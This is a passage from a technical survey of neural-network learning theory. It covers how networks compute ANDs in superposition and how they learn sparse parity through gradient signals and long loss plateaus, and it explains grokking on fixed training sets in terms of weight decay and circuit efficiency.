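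If just one input of the pair is true, a unit in the code produces a false signal only when it is also connected to another true input. As d grows, p becomes small, so such units become rare and averaging dilutes their effect. In Newgas's circuit, every unit receives interference from every true input, but the readout can average over many more units.

Newgas estimates that the readout's variance scales as s²/d for the dense circuit and as s/(√d log²m) for the sparse one, where s is the number of true inputs. On this estimate, the dense circuit is better as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. Newgas notes that the derivation relies on unproved approximations.

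The trained networks were too small to test the sparse construction properly. With m = 100, d = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the formula for p gives 0.67, so most inputs would be connected to most units. Bringing p down to 5% would take about 180,000 units. At the size Newgas tested, the clearest difference is that the trained units have negative weights where the construction has zeros.

#### A limit from counting parameters

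Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many ANDs a network can compute. They consider a network that has to compute the ANDs of a chosen list of m′ pairs, with the inputs and outputs also represented by fewer units than there are features. They count the possible lists. For example, four inputs form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered lists of three different pairs. For one architecture to be able to compute any of these lists, its parameters need at least 120 different settings, which takes 7 bits.

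In general, the number of bits has to grow at least as fast as m′ log m′. A layer with n inputs and n units has n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, the number of units must grow at least as fast as

√(m′ log m′)

Computing 100 times as many features therefore takes at least ten times as many units. Storing features without computing anything new takes far fewer units, since their number can grow as slowly as log m′. Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction for ANDs that comes close to their lower bound, as long as only a fixed number of inputs are true at once.

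This limit doesn't apply to Newgas's hidden layer, because universal AND always requires the same list of conjunctions, and each input and output has its own separate value. Newgas's readout matrix also has about 10 million weights, which the count of 1,000 hidden units doesn't include. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier construction with separate inputs and outputs uses fewer units than their bound.

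#### Sparse codes from a different loss

Training can also produce sparse codes. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units to output each input's value if it was positive and 0 otherwise. Each input was nonzero in 2% of examples.

With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the outputs almost perfectly and did not compute the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it learned all 100 outputs about equally well. Each input then had large positive weights into only five to seven units, and each unit received such weights from 10 to 12 inputs.

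To test whether these sets of units identified the inputs, the researchers placed the activations from one input on another input's units. In every case, the largest output was then the second input's. They also built networks with randomly generated codes. The best of these had codes with little overlap and a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network, so the exact choice of units hardly matters. The trained network made its outputs slightly too small, which reduces the interference that a true input causes in all the other outputs. The task involves no AND, so the experiment supports the idea of sparse codes but not the particular circuit of Hänni and colleagues.

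### A proof that trained units count literals

Barzilai (2026) proves in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that training can produce the features needed for an OR of conjunctions. The input has m blocks of m² bits each, and each block has its own conjunction, which can involve any number of the block's bits or their negations. The label is true if at least one conjunction is satisfied. The network knows where the blocks are, and each block has its own group of ReLU units. The units receive every bit and its negation, which Barzilai calls *literals*, so exactly half the literals are true on any input.

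#### One step on the hidden layer

The first stage of training is a single step on a batch of examples. Each hidden weight moves by exactly 1 against its slope, or stays where it is if the slope is zero. While calculating the slopes, the algorithm adds random noise to every unit's constant, drawn separately for each example. In a few units, the noise happens to make the unit active only on a small set of examples whose label is true, so only those examples affect the unit's weights.

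Suppose that a block has four bits, that its conjunction is "x₁ and not x₂", and that one such unit, with a positive output weight, is active on the examples 1010 and 1000. Five literals are true in at least one of them: x₁, not-x₂, x₃, not-x₃ and not-x₄. Their weights rise by 1, while those of not-x₁, x₂ and x₄ don't change. Every input makes four of the eight literals true, so if we leave out the constant and the small starting weights, the unit's sum is

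4 − (how many of not-x₁, x₂ and x₄ are true)

The unit now counts how many of the literals not-x₁, x₂ and x₄ are true. On the input 0100, for example, the first two are true and the sum is 2. Either of those two being true makes the conjunction false, and the unit always counts them because the examples that shaped it satisfied the conjunction. It counts x₄ only because x₄ was false in both examples, and another example with x₄ true would have removed it.

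#### From counts to conjunctions

Counters with different constants switch off at different counts. Adding and subtracting their outputs can produce a function that is zero whenever the count exceeds a chosen cutoff r. The starting weights differ slightly from unit to unit, and the proof uses these differences to approximate a polynomial that is 1 when no violating literal is true and close to 0 when 1 to r of them are true. The combined function is therefore close to 1 when the conjunction is satisfied and close to 0 otherwise, except on a small fraction of inputs.

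The second stage of training freezes the hidden layer and fits only the output weights, using SGD on new examples without noise. The loss then has no bad local minima. Barzilai shows that good output weights exist and that this stage reaches a loss almost as low as theirs. The trained output weights may differ from those constructed in the proof, so we can't conclude that the final network computes each conjunction the way the construction does.

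#### What the proof covers

The result holds for every distribution of inputs, whereas Glasgow's proof for XOR required independent random bits. For an error of at most ε, the number of training examples times the number of parameters is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)))

By comparison, a weighted sum of features chosen before seeing any data needs at least 2^(cm) features to represent every rule of this kind, where c is a positive constant. Learned features are therefore much more efficient for large enough m, but the advantage may appear only at enormous sizes. If we set the unknown constants to 1 and ignore ε, m^(2/3) log²m doesn't fall below m until m is in the tens of millions, and the input has m³ bits.

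The width is so large because useful counters are rare. The noise has to activate a unit on the right examples, and the proof makes the layer wide enough for this to happen by chance. The experiments of Adler and colleagues used much smaller layers, many updates and no added noise, so the proof doesn't explain how their codes formed. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a comparable result.

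## Sparse parity on fresh data and progress during a flat loss

In *sparse parity*, the label is the parity of k of the n input bits, with k much smaller than n, and the network has to learn which ones. In the +1/−1 coding, we can use the product of the k relevant bits as the label. This equals the parity or its negation, depending on k, but the sign doesn't affect the difficulty. Every batch consists of new random inputs.

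### Why a partly correct guess gives no feedback

Even a guess that contains all but one of the relevant bits does not help predict the label, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and flipping it flips the label. Guesses that include irrelevant bits do no better. If we multiply the label by the product of the guessed bits, every bit in both sets cancels, because its square is 1. Unless the two sets are identical, what remains is a product of random bits, which averages zero. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets, and for all but the correct one, the product of the bits matches the label on exactly half of the inputs.

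The *statistical query* model, which Kearns introduced in 1998, turns this into a lower bound. In this model the learner can only ask for averages and never sees individual examples. Each query asks for the average of a quantity between −1 and 1, calculated from the input and the label, and the answer may be wrong by up to τ. The informative part of a query has the form y·g(x), where y is the label. Its average is the Fourier coefficient of g on the set of relevant bits. By Parseval's theorem the squared coefficients of g add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient as large as τ. For all the other sets, zero is an acceptable answer, so the learner can't use the query to tell them apart.

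With τ = 0.1, each query therefore singles out at most 100 sets, so searching through all 27,405 takes at least 274 queries. In general, the number of queries times 1/τ² must grow like n^k. This limit matters for neural networks because gradient descent also uses averages. Each slope is a quantity calculated from inputs and labels and averaged over a batch, and its error shrinks as the batch grows.

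Despite the bound, about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the set. Distinguishing 27,405 sets, for example, takes only about 15 yes-or-no answers. The bound doesn't apply to algorithms that use examples one by one. Each noiseless label gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves about n such equations in roughly n³ operations, whatever k is. This method fails when some labels are wrong, and researchers believe that every algorithm then needs a number of operations that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k.

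### Networks that solve the task

Barak and colleagues tested fifteen network designs. Six had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or the k-th power as the activation function. Eight used oscillating activation functions, such as zigzag or sine-shaped ones, which let a single unit compute parity. The last, which they call a *PolyNet*, multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs.

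They combined these designs with n = 10, 20 or 30, k = 2, 3 or 4, batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on a test batch within 100,000 steps with at least one of the four learning rates tried. A small Transformer and layers with only k units, the fewest that can represent the parity, also succeeded, but less reliably and only with batches of at least 16 examples.

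In most designs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. The exception was wide layers of units that raise their sum to the k-th power, where the error fell steadily from the start. This shows that a network can learn parity without a plateau.

The number of steps until success was at most c·n^(αk), where c and α are small constants that depend on the design. At larger n, with the learning rate held constant, training time grew faster than this bound, so the bound applies only to small problems.

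Barak and his co-authors flipped some of the labels at random to test whether the networks were carrying out something like Gaussian elimination. Networks with 100 ReLU units still found three relevant bits among 50 when 49% of the labels were wrong, although training took much longer. Gaussian elimination would have failed with far less noise.

### Random search as a rival explanation

Barak and colleagues gave several reasons for rejecting the idea that the noise in SGD moves the weights randomly until they happen to land near a solution. Such a random search would also produce a long plateau followed by a sudden success.

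Random search would sometimes succeed early. If every guess has the same small chance of being right, about 1% of searches finish within the first hundredth of the average time, or about 10,000 in a million runs. The researchers plotted the training times of a million runs and found no successes near the start.

Training runs from the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time on different random batches, while runs from different starting weights took very different amounts of time. If noise in the batches drove the search, the reverse should be true.

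Extra units would speed up a random search, because each could search separately. In experiments with k = 3, n = 30, 40 or 50, and widths from one unit to three million, training time stopped improving at large widths. Width helped mainly by making very slow runs rarer.

Finally, the training time depended on k. Random starting weights are not biased toward solutions with few relevant bits, and the probability that they lie close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially with n. A blind search through weight space should therefore take exponentially long in n, even for k = 2. A search through sets of k bits would take time that scales like n^k, but nothing in the networks restricts them to such sets, and the training time grew faster than n^k on the larger problems.

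### The signal in the first gradient

The label has no correlation with any small set of bits, so it isn't obvious what the gradient could contain. To find out, Barak and colleagues considered a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Take the loss to be −y·h, which falls when the unit responds more strongly to inputs whose label is +1. At each step, gradient descent changes the weight of bit i by the learning rate times

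push on bit i = average of y·xᵢ·A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the unit is active on the input and 0 otherwise. Since y is the product of the relevant bits, multiplying it by xᵢ has one of two effects. If bit i is relevant, it cancels, and the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits remains. If it is irrelevant, it joins the product, which then has k + 1 bits. The push is therefore the Fourier coefficient of A on k − 1 bits for a relevant bit, and on k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one.

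With all weights equal to 1 and n odd, the unit is active exactly when most of the bits are true. So A(x) = (1 + M(x))/2, where the majority function M is +1 if most bits are true and −1 otherwise. Each push is half the corresponding coefficient of M.

For n = 5 and y = x₁x₂, we can find the pushes by counting. The unit is active on 16 of the 32 inputs. We add up y·x₁ = x₂ over those 16 inputs for bit 1, and y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃ for bit 3.

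| True bits in the input | Number of inputs | Sum of x₂ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| four | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| five | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 16 | 6 | −2 |
| divided by 32 | | 3/16 | −1/16 |

The coefficients of majority are twice these values, 3/8 and −1/8. So each relevant weight gets three times the push of an irrelevant one, in the opposite direction, although neither relevant bit is correlated with the label. Barak et al. call the difference in size between the two coefficients a *Fourier gap*. The pushes arise because the unit is inactive on half of the inputs. If it were active on all of them, every push would be zero.

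In general, the push on a relevant bit is larger by a factor of

(n − k)/(k − 1)

This ratio improves as n grows, but both pushes shrink. For n = 31 and k = 4, they are 0.0025 and 0.0003 in size. A single example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to each push, so its noise is about 0.7. Averaging around 100,000 examples reduces the noise to the size of the gap. The gap shrinks roughly like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows like n^(k−1).

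The calculation works only for even k. Majority changes sign when every bit is flipped, so its coefficients on sets with an even number of bits are zero. If k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, and the gradient is zero for every weight. Adding a constant to the unit's sum breaks this symmetry, which is why networks can also learn parities of three bits.

The signal also depends on the unit's nonlinear function. If a unit squares its sum, the factor that replaces A(x) is a weighted sum of single bits and contains no products of bits. The first layer therefore receives no signal for k > 2 when trained on its own. With a second hidden layer of squaring units, the slopes for the first layer also include the later layer's response, which supplies the missing products. Such networks learned parities of up to four bits in all ten runs.

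Random starting weights of +1 and −1 change only the signs of the pushes, not their size. For starting weights from a continuous distribution, Barak and colleagues have numerical evidence but no proof. At n = 15, they found gaps comparable to that of majority reasonably often.

### Repeated steps

Suppose we train the unit in the five-bit example with a learning rate of 0.01, using the exact average over all 32 inputs at each step.

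| Step | Each relevant weight | Each irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 178 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 2.14 | 0.49 |
| 889 | 3.11 | 0.00 |

Up to step 178, the pushes stay at 3/16 and −1/16 because the unit is still active on the same inputs. The relevant weights then become large enough that, when x₁ and x₂ agree, they determine whether the unit is active, whatever the values of the three irrelevant bits. This changes which inputs activate the unit, and the pushes become 1/4 and −1/8. Their sizes still differ by 1/8, but both kinds of weight now change faster because of the progress already made, much as the signal speeds up its own growth in Glasgow's proof for XOR. By step 889, the unit computes ReLU(3.11(x₁ + x₂)), which detects the conjunction "x₁ and x₂".

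Small batches add noise, but the signal outgrows it over many steps because the signal grows in proportion to the number of steps and the noise only with the square root of that number. The values below show the typical movement of a weight, in multiples of the learning rate, for n = 31, k = 4 and one example per step, assuming the average pushes stay at their starting values.

| Steps | Signal, relevant bit | Signal, irrelevant bit | Noise |
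|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 249 | 28 | 224 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,490 | 277 | 707 |

In real training, the weights drift from their starting values, and so do the average gradients. Barak and colleagues suspect that this drift explains why training takes disproportionately long at large n.

### Why the loss stays flat

The weights can change considerably before the accuracy does. Barak and colleagues calculated this exactly for a simplified PolyNet. They divided the inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant bit. The network forms one weighted sum per block and outputs the product of these sums.

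For this network, the average push on each irrelevant weight is exactly zero. The push on a relevant weight is the product of the other blocks' relevant weights. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, the relevant weights share a common value v that grows at the rate v². With infinitely small steps and time measured in suitable units, this gives

v = 1/(1 − t)

which becomes infinite at t = 1. The table shows the approximate accuracy with 100 bits in each block.

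| Time | Relevant weight | Irrelevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 50.2% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1 | 100% |

At t = 0.5, each relevant weight is already twice as large as any other, so someone inspecting the weights could identify all three relevant bits. But accuracy has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. In each block, the 99 irrelevant bits together still outweigh the relevant one, so the sign of the sum agrees with the relevant bit only slightly more often than chance. The output is correct only when an even number of the three signs are wrong, so its advantage over chance is the product of three small numbers.

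Accuracy reaches 51% at about t = 0.71. With 10,000 bits per block, this happens at about t = 0.97, so the plateau lasts almost all of training. Barak and co-authors prove that for k of at least 3, the share of time spent near chance approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

The simplified PolyNet provably learns with batches of any size, including single examples. The proof requires on the order of (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, far more than the lower bound, and favourable starting signs, which occur with probability one half. The theorem for ordinary ReLU networks assumes a batch of about n^k examples, which makes the relevant bits stand out after a single step. It therefore shows that the signal exists but doesn't describe the long plateau seen with small batches.

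### Single bits, counts or the parity

Random starting features can't explain the success of a hidden layer with ten units. Barak and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of features chosen before training fails on at least one k-bit parity unless the number of features, or the size of their weights, is very large. With weights of moderate size, the number of features has to grow like n^k. By contrast, four untrained units are usually enough for XOR of two bits with no noise bits.

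Their proof for ReLU networks shows what the trained units compute. The weights start at +1 or −1. The first step removes these starting values and keeps only the push, after which every relevant weight has nearly the same size and every irrelevant weight is close to zero. A unit then computes approximately

ReLU((±x₁ ± x₂ … ± xₖ)/(2k) + b)

where b is the unit's constant. The signs are the starting signs of the relevant weights, or all of their opposites. The unit therefore counts how many relevant bits match a particular pattern, and it responds once the count passes a threshold. It encodes neither a single bit nor the parity. A conjunction is the extreme case, in which the threshold is so high that only a complete match activates the unit.

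The output layer can build the parity from such counts. Let c be the number of true bits among four relevant ones. Then

y = 1 − 2c + 4 ReLU(c − 1) − 4 ReLU(c − 2) + 4 ReLU(c − 3)

is +1 when c is 0, 2 or 4 and −1 when c is 1 or 3. Each unit bends the line at a different count, and the output zigzags between the two labels.

If a layer contained only these four units, all inputs with the same count would produce the same activations. The label could be decoded perfectly from these activations, but the best guess at x₁ would be right on 11 of the 16 combinations of relevant bits. But in a layer wide enough for the proof, only one unit in eight has the same sign on all four relevant bits. The others count how many relevant bits match a mixed pattern of signs, and some have constants so large that they are active on nearly every input. A linear probe could combine these units to recover every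 relevant bit.

The proof builds its solution from the units with matching signs, but training the output weights may lead to a different solution. The solution also depends on the activation function. For example, a single sine unit with equal weights on the relevant bits outputs the parity, because the sine alternates between +1 and −1 as the number of 1s among those bits rises.

### Measuring progress during the plateau

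Barak and colleagues call a quantity a *progress measure* if it is calculated from the current weights and helps predict how much longer training will take. The simplest one is based on the weights on the relevant bits. In a single sine unit and a layer of ten ReLU units, these weights grew gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

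To follow the weights in this way, one has to know which bits are relevant. Another measure doesn't require that:

ρ = the largest change in any weight since the start of training

If the labels contained no signal, each weight would follow a random walk and ρ would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. A steady push from the gradient makes ρ grow in proportion to the number of steps. In experiments, ρ distinguished training on parity from training on noise during the plateau, while the loss curves did not.

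They also calculated the Fourier gap directly, using all 2ⁿ inputs, at different points in training. For a sine unit, the gap was positive at the start, slightly smaller than majority's, and grew during training. Their theorems for ReLU networks establish the gap at the starting weights but don't explain this growth.

The definition of a progress measure is so broad that, as Barak and his co-authors acknowledge, even an algorithm that works through a fixed list of all possible sets has one: its position in the list. Finding a progress measure therefore rules out only a search without memory. The stronger evidence is that the growing quantity is made up of the weights the solution needs, and that the gradient calculation predicts which weights will grow.

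### Trading width, data, compute and luck

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, rewrite the statistical query bound as a budget. For a network with r parameters trained for T steps, with each slope accurate to within τ, there is some parity on which training succeeds with a probability of at most δ if

r × T / (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × (number of possible sets)

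In that case, an adversary who can change each slope by up to τ can keep the weights from containing any information about the relevant bits. Estimating a slope to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the four quantities correspond to model size, training time, data and luck. A shortage of one can be made up with more of another, and accepting a lower probability of success reduces how much of the other three is needed.

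This bound rules out very little at the sizes used in small experiments. With n = 50 and k = 4, half the number of sets is 115,150. A network with 100 hidden units has about 5,200 parameters, so for a success probability of one half, it exceeds the bound after a dozen steps, even with the least precise slopes. The bound is mainly useful for showing how the required computation grows with n and k.

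Edelman and colleagues changed the starting weights to show that networks can make such trades. Each unit begins with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest. If those s bits include all k relevant ones, the unit has to find them among s bits instead of n, which takes far fewer examples.

With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one unit in 809 starts with all four relevant bits. For such a unit, the number of examples needed to detect the gap scales with 20³ = 8,000 instead of 100³ = 1,000,000. A narrow layer probably contains no such units, but a wide one is likely to contain several, and training can then increase their influence on the output. Edelman and colleagues prove that this works for even k, with a width of about (n/s)^k and a number of examples that grows like n²s^(k−1).

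They also trained about 200,000 networks on fixed training sets of different sizes. Networks with wider layers succeeded with less data and in fewer steps, and they failed less often. Among the sparse initializations they compared, two nonzero weights per unit worked best.

This seems to contradict the finding that width gives little speed-up on fresh data. The difference probably comes from how much the units vary. With dense starting weights and unlimited data, most units receive a similar signal, so thousands of units take about as long as a few. When examples are scarce, success depends on the few units that start with an unusually strong signal, and a wider layer contains more of them.

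### Matching the lower bound

The ReLU theorem of Barak and colleagues uses about n^(k+1) examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues reduced this to about n^(k−1) in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024). Each example gives one slope for each of the n weights of every unit, and the number of units doesn't depend on n, so the total number of slopes averaged grows like n^k. This matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors.

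Their hidden units raise the weighted sum to the k-th power. The ideal network has 2^k of them, one for each pattern of signs on the relevant bits, and the output weight is the product of those signs. For k = 2 this gives

2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

As in the ReLU proof, each unit's output depends on a signed count of the relevant bits, and the parity appears only when the output layer combines these outputs.

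The k-th power gives a cleaner signal. In the push, the sum raised to the power k − 1 replaces A(x). This power contains no product of k + 1 different bits, so the average push on every irrelevant weight is zero. The average push on each relevant weight has size k! if the starting weights are +1 or −1. The push is noisy, though, because the (k−1)-th power of a sum of n random signs is typically about n^((k−1)/2). Averaging this noise down to a constant size takes about n^(k−1) examples.

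Kou and colleagues use a modified SGD in which each weight moves by a fixed amount against its gradient, or not at all if the gradient is smaller than a threshold, and all weights shrink slightly at every step. The fixed amount keeps units with large gradients from changing faster than the others, and the threshold removes most of the noise on irrelevant weights. The output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, and choosing the right power for the activation function requires knowing k. The result therefore shows that a gradient method can reach the bound, but not that standard training does.

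The table compares how the guarantees grow with n when k is fixed, leaving out logarithmic factors and the desired accuracy.

| Result | Hidden units | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | independent of n | n^(k+1) | n |
| Edelman and colleagues, s nonzero starting weights | (n/s)^k | n²s^(k−1) | independent of n |
| Kou and colleagues | independent of n | n^(k−1) | log n |

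Kou and colleagues cite a method by Suzuki and colleagues that needs only about n examples for any k, but it takes much more computation because the network's width and the number of training steps both grow exponentially with n.

### Hardness for a fixed parity

The bound of Edelman and colleagues guarantees that some parity of k bits is hard for a given training procedure, but doesn't identify which one. A procedure could be set up to favour a particular set of bits. Paren, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) formalised the hardness of fixed parities for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and proved guarantees of failure that are exponential in k.

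Such results are compatible with the successes of Barak and others because they concern what happens as k grows. For fixed k, n^k is a polynomial in n, and for k between 2 and 4 an ordinary computer can handle the computation. The amount of computation rises steeply with k. Among 30 bits there are 435 sets of two, 27,405 sets of four, 5.9 million sets of eight and 155 million sets of fifteen. Training still performs roughly as much computation as the lower bound requires, but does so gradually instead of by testing one set after another.

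The combination also depends on uniformly random inputs and a label with no simpler component. If one relevant bit, or the product of two, were correlated with the label, the network could learn that correlation first and use it to find the other relevant bits.

### Feature changes under a flat loss in modular addition

Parity plateaus occur before the network's accuracy shows any learning. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that features changed during a different kind of plateau, after the network had fitted its training set. They trained networks on modular addition, where the input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 30 and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 31. Each network had one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and saw only a fixed subset of the possible pairs during training.

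The researchers chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000 before starting the 20 runs they report, so they could not pick out a flat stretch afterwards. Throughout this interval, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on pairs outside the training set rose from zero to above 90%.

One measure of the hidden layer was the share of the variation in its activations that depends only on the sum of the two numbers modulo 31, which rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Another was the accuracy of a linear readout, much like a linear probe, fitted to the hidden activations on the training pairs alone. This readout reached 90% accuracy on the remaining pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. The hidden layer therefore contained usable information about the sum well before the output weights made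 full use of it.

The training method made such changes more likely. Apart from a gradual shrinking of the weights, each update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights kept moving while the loss was flat. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that features can change while the loss is flat, but their proof covers only starting weights constructed for the purpose. For random starting weights, the evidence is experimental.

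## Sparse parity from a fixed training set: memorising first, the rule later

When every batch is new, a network can lower its training loss on parity only by finding the relevant bits. With a fixed training set, it can also use chance correlations between the irrelevant bits and the labels. In a sample of 1,000 random examples, an irrelevant bit typically agrees with the label on about 16 more or fewer than 500. These correlations average out over fresh batches, but when the network trains on the same examples repeatedly, they push its weights in the same direction on every pass.

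Early in training, the accidental pushes can outweigh the useful ones. For example, suppose the label is a parity of 3 bits among 40, and a ReLU unit starts with weights of equal size and a bias that makes it active on 16% of inputs. Averaged over fresh data, the push on each relevant weight is about 0.006. With a sample of 1,000 examples, the accidental push on a weight is typically about 0.013. Adding new examples would reduce the accidental push, but making more passes through the same ones does not.

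A large enough network can fit a fixed training set without using the rule. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 output weights, which are generally enough to fit any labels on 1,000 examples, even if the hidden layer stays random. Training loss then falls close to zero while accuracy on new inputs stays at 50%. On fresh data, training loss plateaus instead, because each batch contains examples the network has not seen before.

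The examples are still enough to identify the rule, because the correct set of three bits matches the label on all 1,000 of them, while the best of the other 9,879 sets matches on only about 56%. If training continues, accuracy on new inputs sometimes rises abruptly long after the network has fitted the examples. This is called *grokking*, and Power and colleagues first documented it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks.

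### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside networks while they grokked parity. They used the same sizes as above, with 40 bits, 3 of them relevant, 1,000 training examples and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. They trained five networks with SGD on batches of 32, using the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − output × label), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Training accuracy reached 100% early, and test accuracy jumped from chance to 100% much later.

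To find the units that determine the output, Merrill and colleagues ranked the hidden units by the *norm* of their incoming weights (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They then removed as many of the lowest-norm units as they could without changing any prediction. Before the jump, this left a large, dense subnetwork. At the jump, the number of remaining units fell by orders of magnitude, and it ended at 6 in three runs and 8 in the other two.

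They traced these final units back through training and compared them with all the other units and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before the jump, when the norm of the final units began to grow rapidly. Most of the other units shrank slowly. The units that had dominated when the network first fitted the training set grew slightly before the jump and then faded.

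The researchers picked the units with the largest weights at the end of training, which explains some of this growth. It doesn't explain the timing, because those units could have become large at any point in training. The norm also changes little when only a few weights grow. If a unit has 40 weights of equal size, doubling the three relevant ones raises its norm by only 11%. Similar norms before the jump therefore don't rule out the gradual growth of relevant weights that Barak and colleagues measured on fresh data.

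By the end of training, the 6 or 8 final units are enough to compute the rule. When the researchers removed all the other units, more than 99% of the hidden layer, the network made the same predictions on the test inputs and its accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed only the final units, the predictions matched the full network's less closely, so the other units don't compute the rule as well.

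The same comparison is little help in understanding the period before the jump. The full network was then no better than chance on new inputs, so a group of units could match its outputs without being right. To find out whether the small group already computed parity, one would have to measure the group's own accuracy.

The dense subnetwork may also do more than store examples. Merrill and colleagues trained small Transformers on modular addition, where swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer. Before the jump, test accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose swapped version was in the training set. On division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy was near zero.

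### What six or eight units could compute

Eight units can compute the parity of three bits if each unit detects a different combination of the bits' values. A linear probe could then read all three bits from the layer, as it could with the four conjunction detectors for XOR. Merrill and colleagues also construct a network with six units. Four of them detect the combinations labelled +1, and two broader units make the output negative on the rest. The trained subnetworks had six or eight units, so Merrill and colleagues suspect that these subnetworks were variants of the two designs.

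The sizes alone are weak evidence that each unit detects a single combination. Eight units that each count matches with a different pattern of signs, as in the proofs for fresh data, would give the same number. Recording each unit's response to the eight combinations would distinguish these two cases.

An even smaller network, with four units, can compute the same parity from the number of true bits. None of the five runs ended with this network, so training did not minimise the number of units.

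### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Once a network has fitted the training set, the loss is close to zero and differs little between solutions that fit equally well. Weight decay still favours solutions that produce the required outputs with small weights, because in its usual form it acts like a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

We can compare this penalty for two hand-built solutions that output +1 or −1 on every training example. The first uses eight conjunction detectors of the form

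ReLU(±x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ − 1)

one for each pattern of signs. The second is a lookup table with one unit per training example. Each of its units has a weight of +1 or −1 from every bit, matching its example, and a constant of −20. Its own example gives it an activation of 20. A random input activates it only by matching at least 31 of the 40 bits, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights, after we rescale each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to minimise it.

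| Solution | Units | Sum per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight conjunctions | 8 | 2.0 | 16 |
| lookup table, 1,000 examples | 1,000 | 2.1 | 2,100 |
| lookup table, 5 examples | 5 | 2.1 | 10 |

The rule needs eight units however many examples there are, while the lookup table needs another unit for each example. Both types of unit use almost the same resources, so the lookup table uses less in total only for very small training sets. A trained network can memorise with fewer resources than this by sharing units between examples, which would raise the training-set size at which the rule starts to use less.

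*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes this account for grokking in general. A solution that generalises is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces larger outputs for the same parameter norm. Its hypothesis is that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general solution does not.

The change from one solution to the other could then happen in four steps:

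1. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, and the outputs for some training examples fall below the required size of 1.
2. The hinge loss for those examples is no longer zero, so they push on the weights again.
3. A unit that detects one of the eight combinations responds to about an eighth of the training set, and all those examples have the same label. Their pushes add up. A memorising unit gets support from few examples, or from many whose pushes partly cancel.
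4. The units for the rule grow, so the examples need less help from the others, and weight decay continues to shrink those.

Merrill and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. With these settings, the usual form of weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient from the loss would halve in about 22 passes through the training set.

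This argument may also explain why the four-unit network did not appear. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, not the number of units, and the smallest sum for the four-unit network is 18, slightly more than the 16 for eight conjunctions.

The delay depends on how quickly a network learns each solution, as well as on how efficient each one is. Song and Ye study this in modular arithmetic in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*. They find that grokking results from a competition between the speeds of memorising and generalising, and that it doesn't appear as soon as a model is large enough to memorise its training set.

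For parity, Merrill and colleagues observed that a few units grew and the others declined, and they observed when each happened. They attribute the small subnetwork to weight decay, and they saw the same pattern with weight decay a tenth as strong and with four relevant bits. However, they report no run without weight decay, so they did not test whether it is necessary. They also did not measure the pushes in steps 2 and 3.

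Results from other tasks only partly support the account. Xu and colleagues proved in 2026 that slow weight decay after an early fit produces grokking in ridge regression, a linear method. But in 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, by making the network's features change slowly. So weight decay can end the delay, but it isn't required in every setting. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews the theories of grokking.

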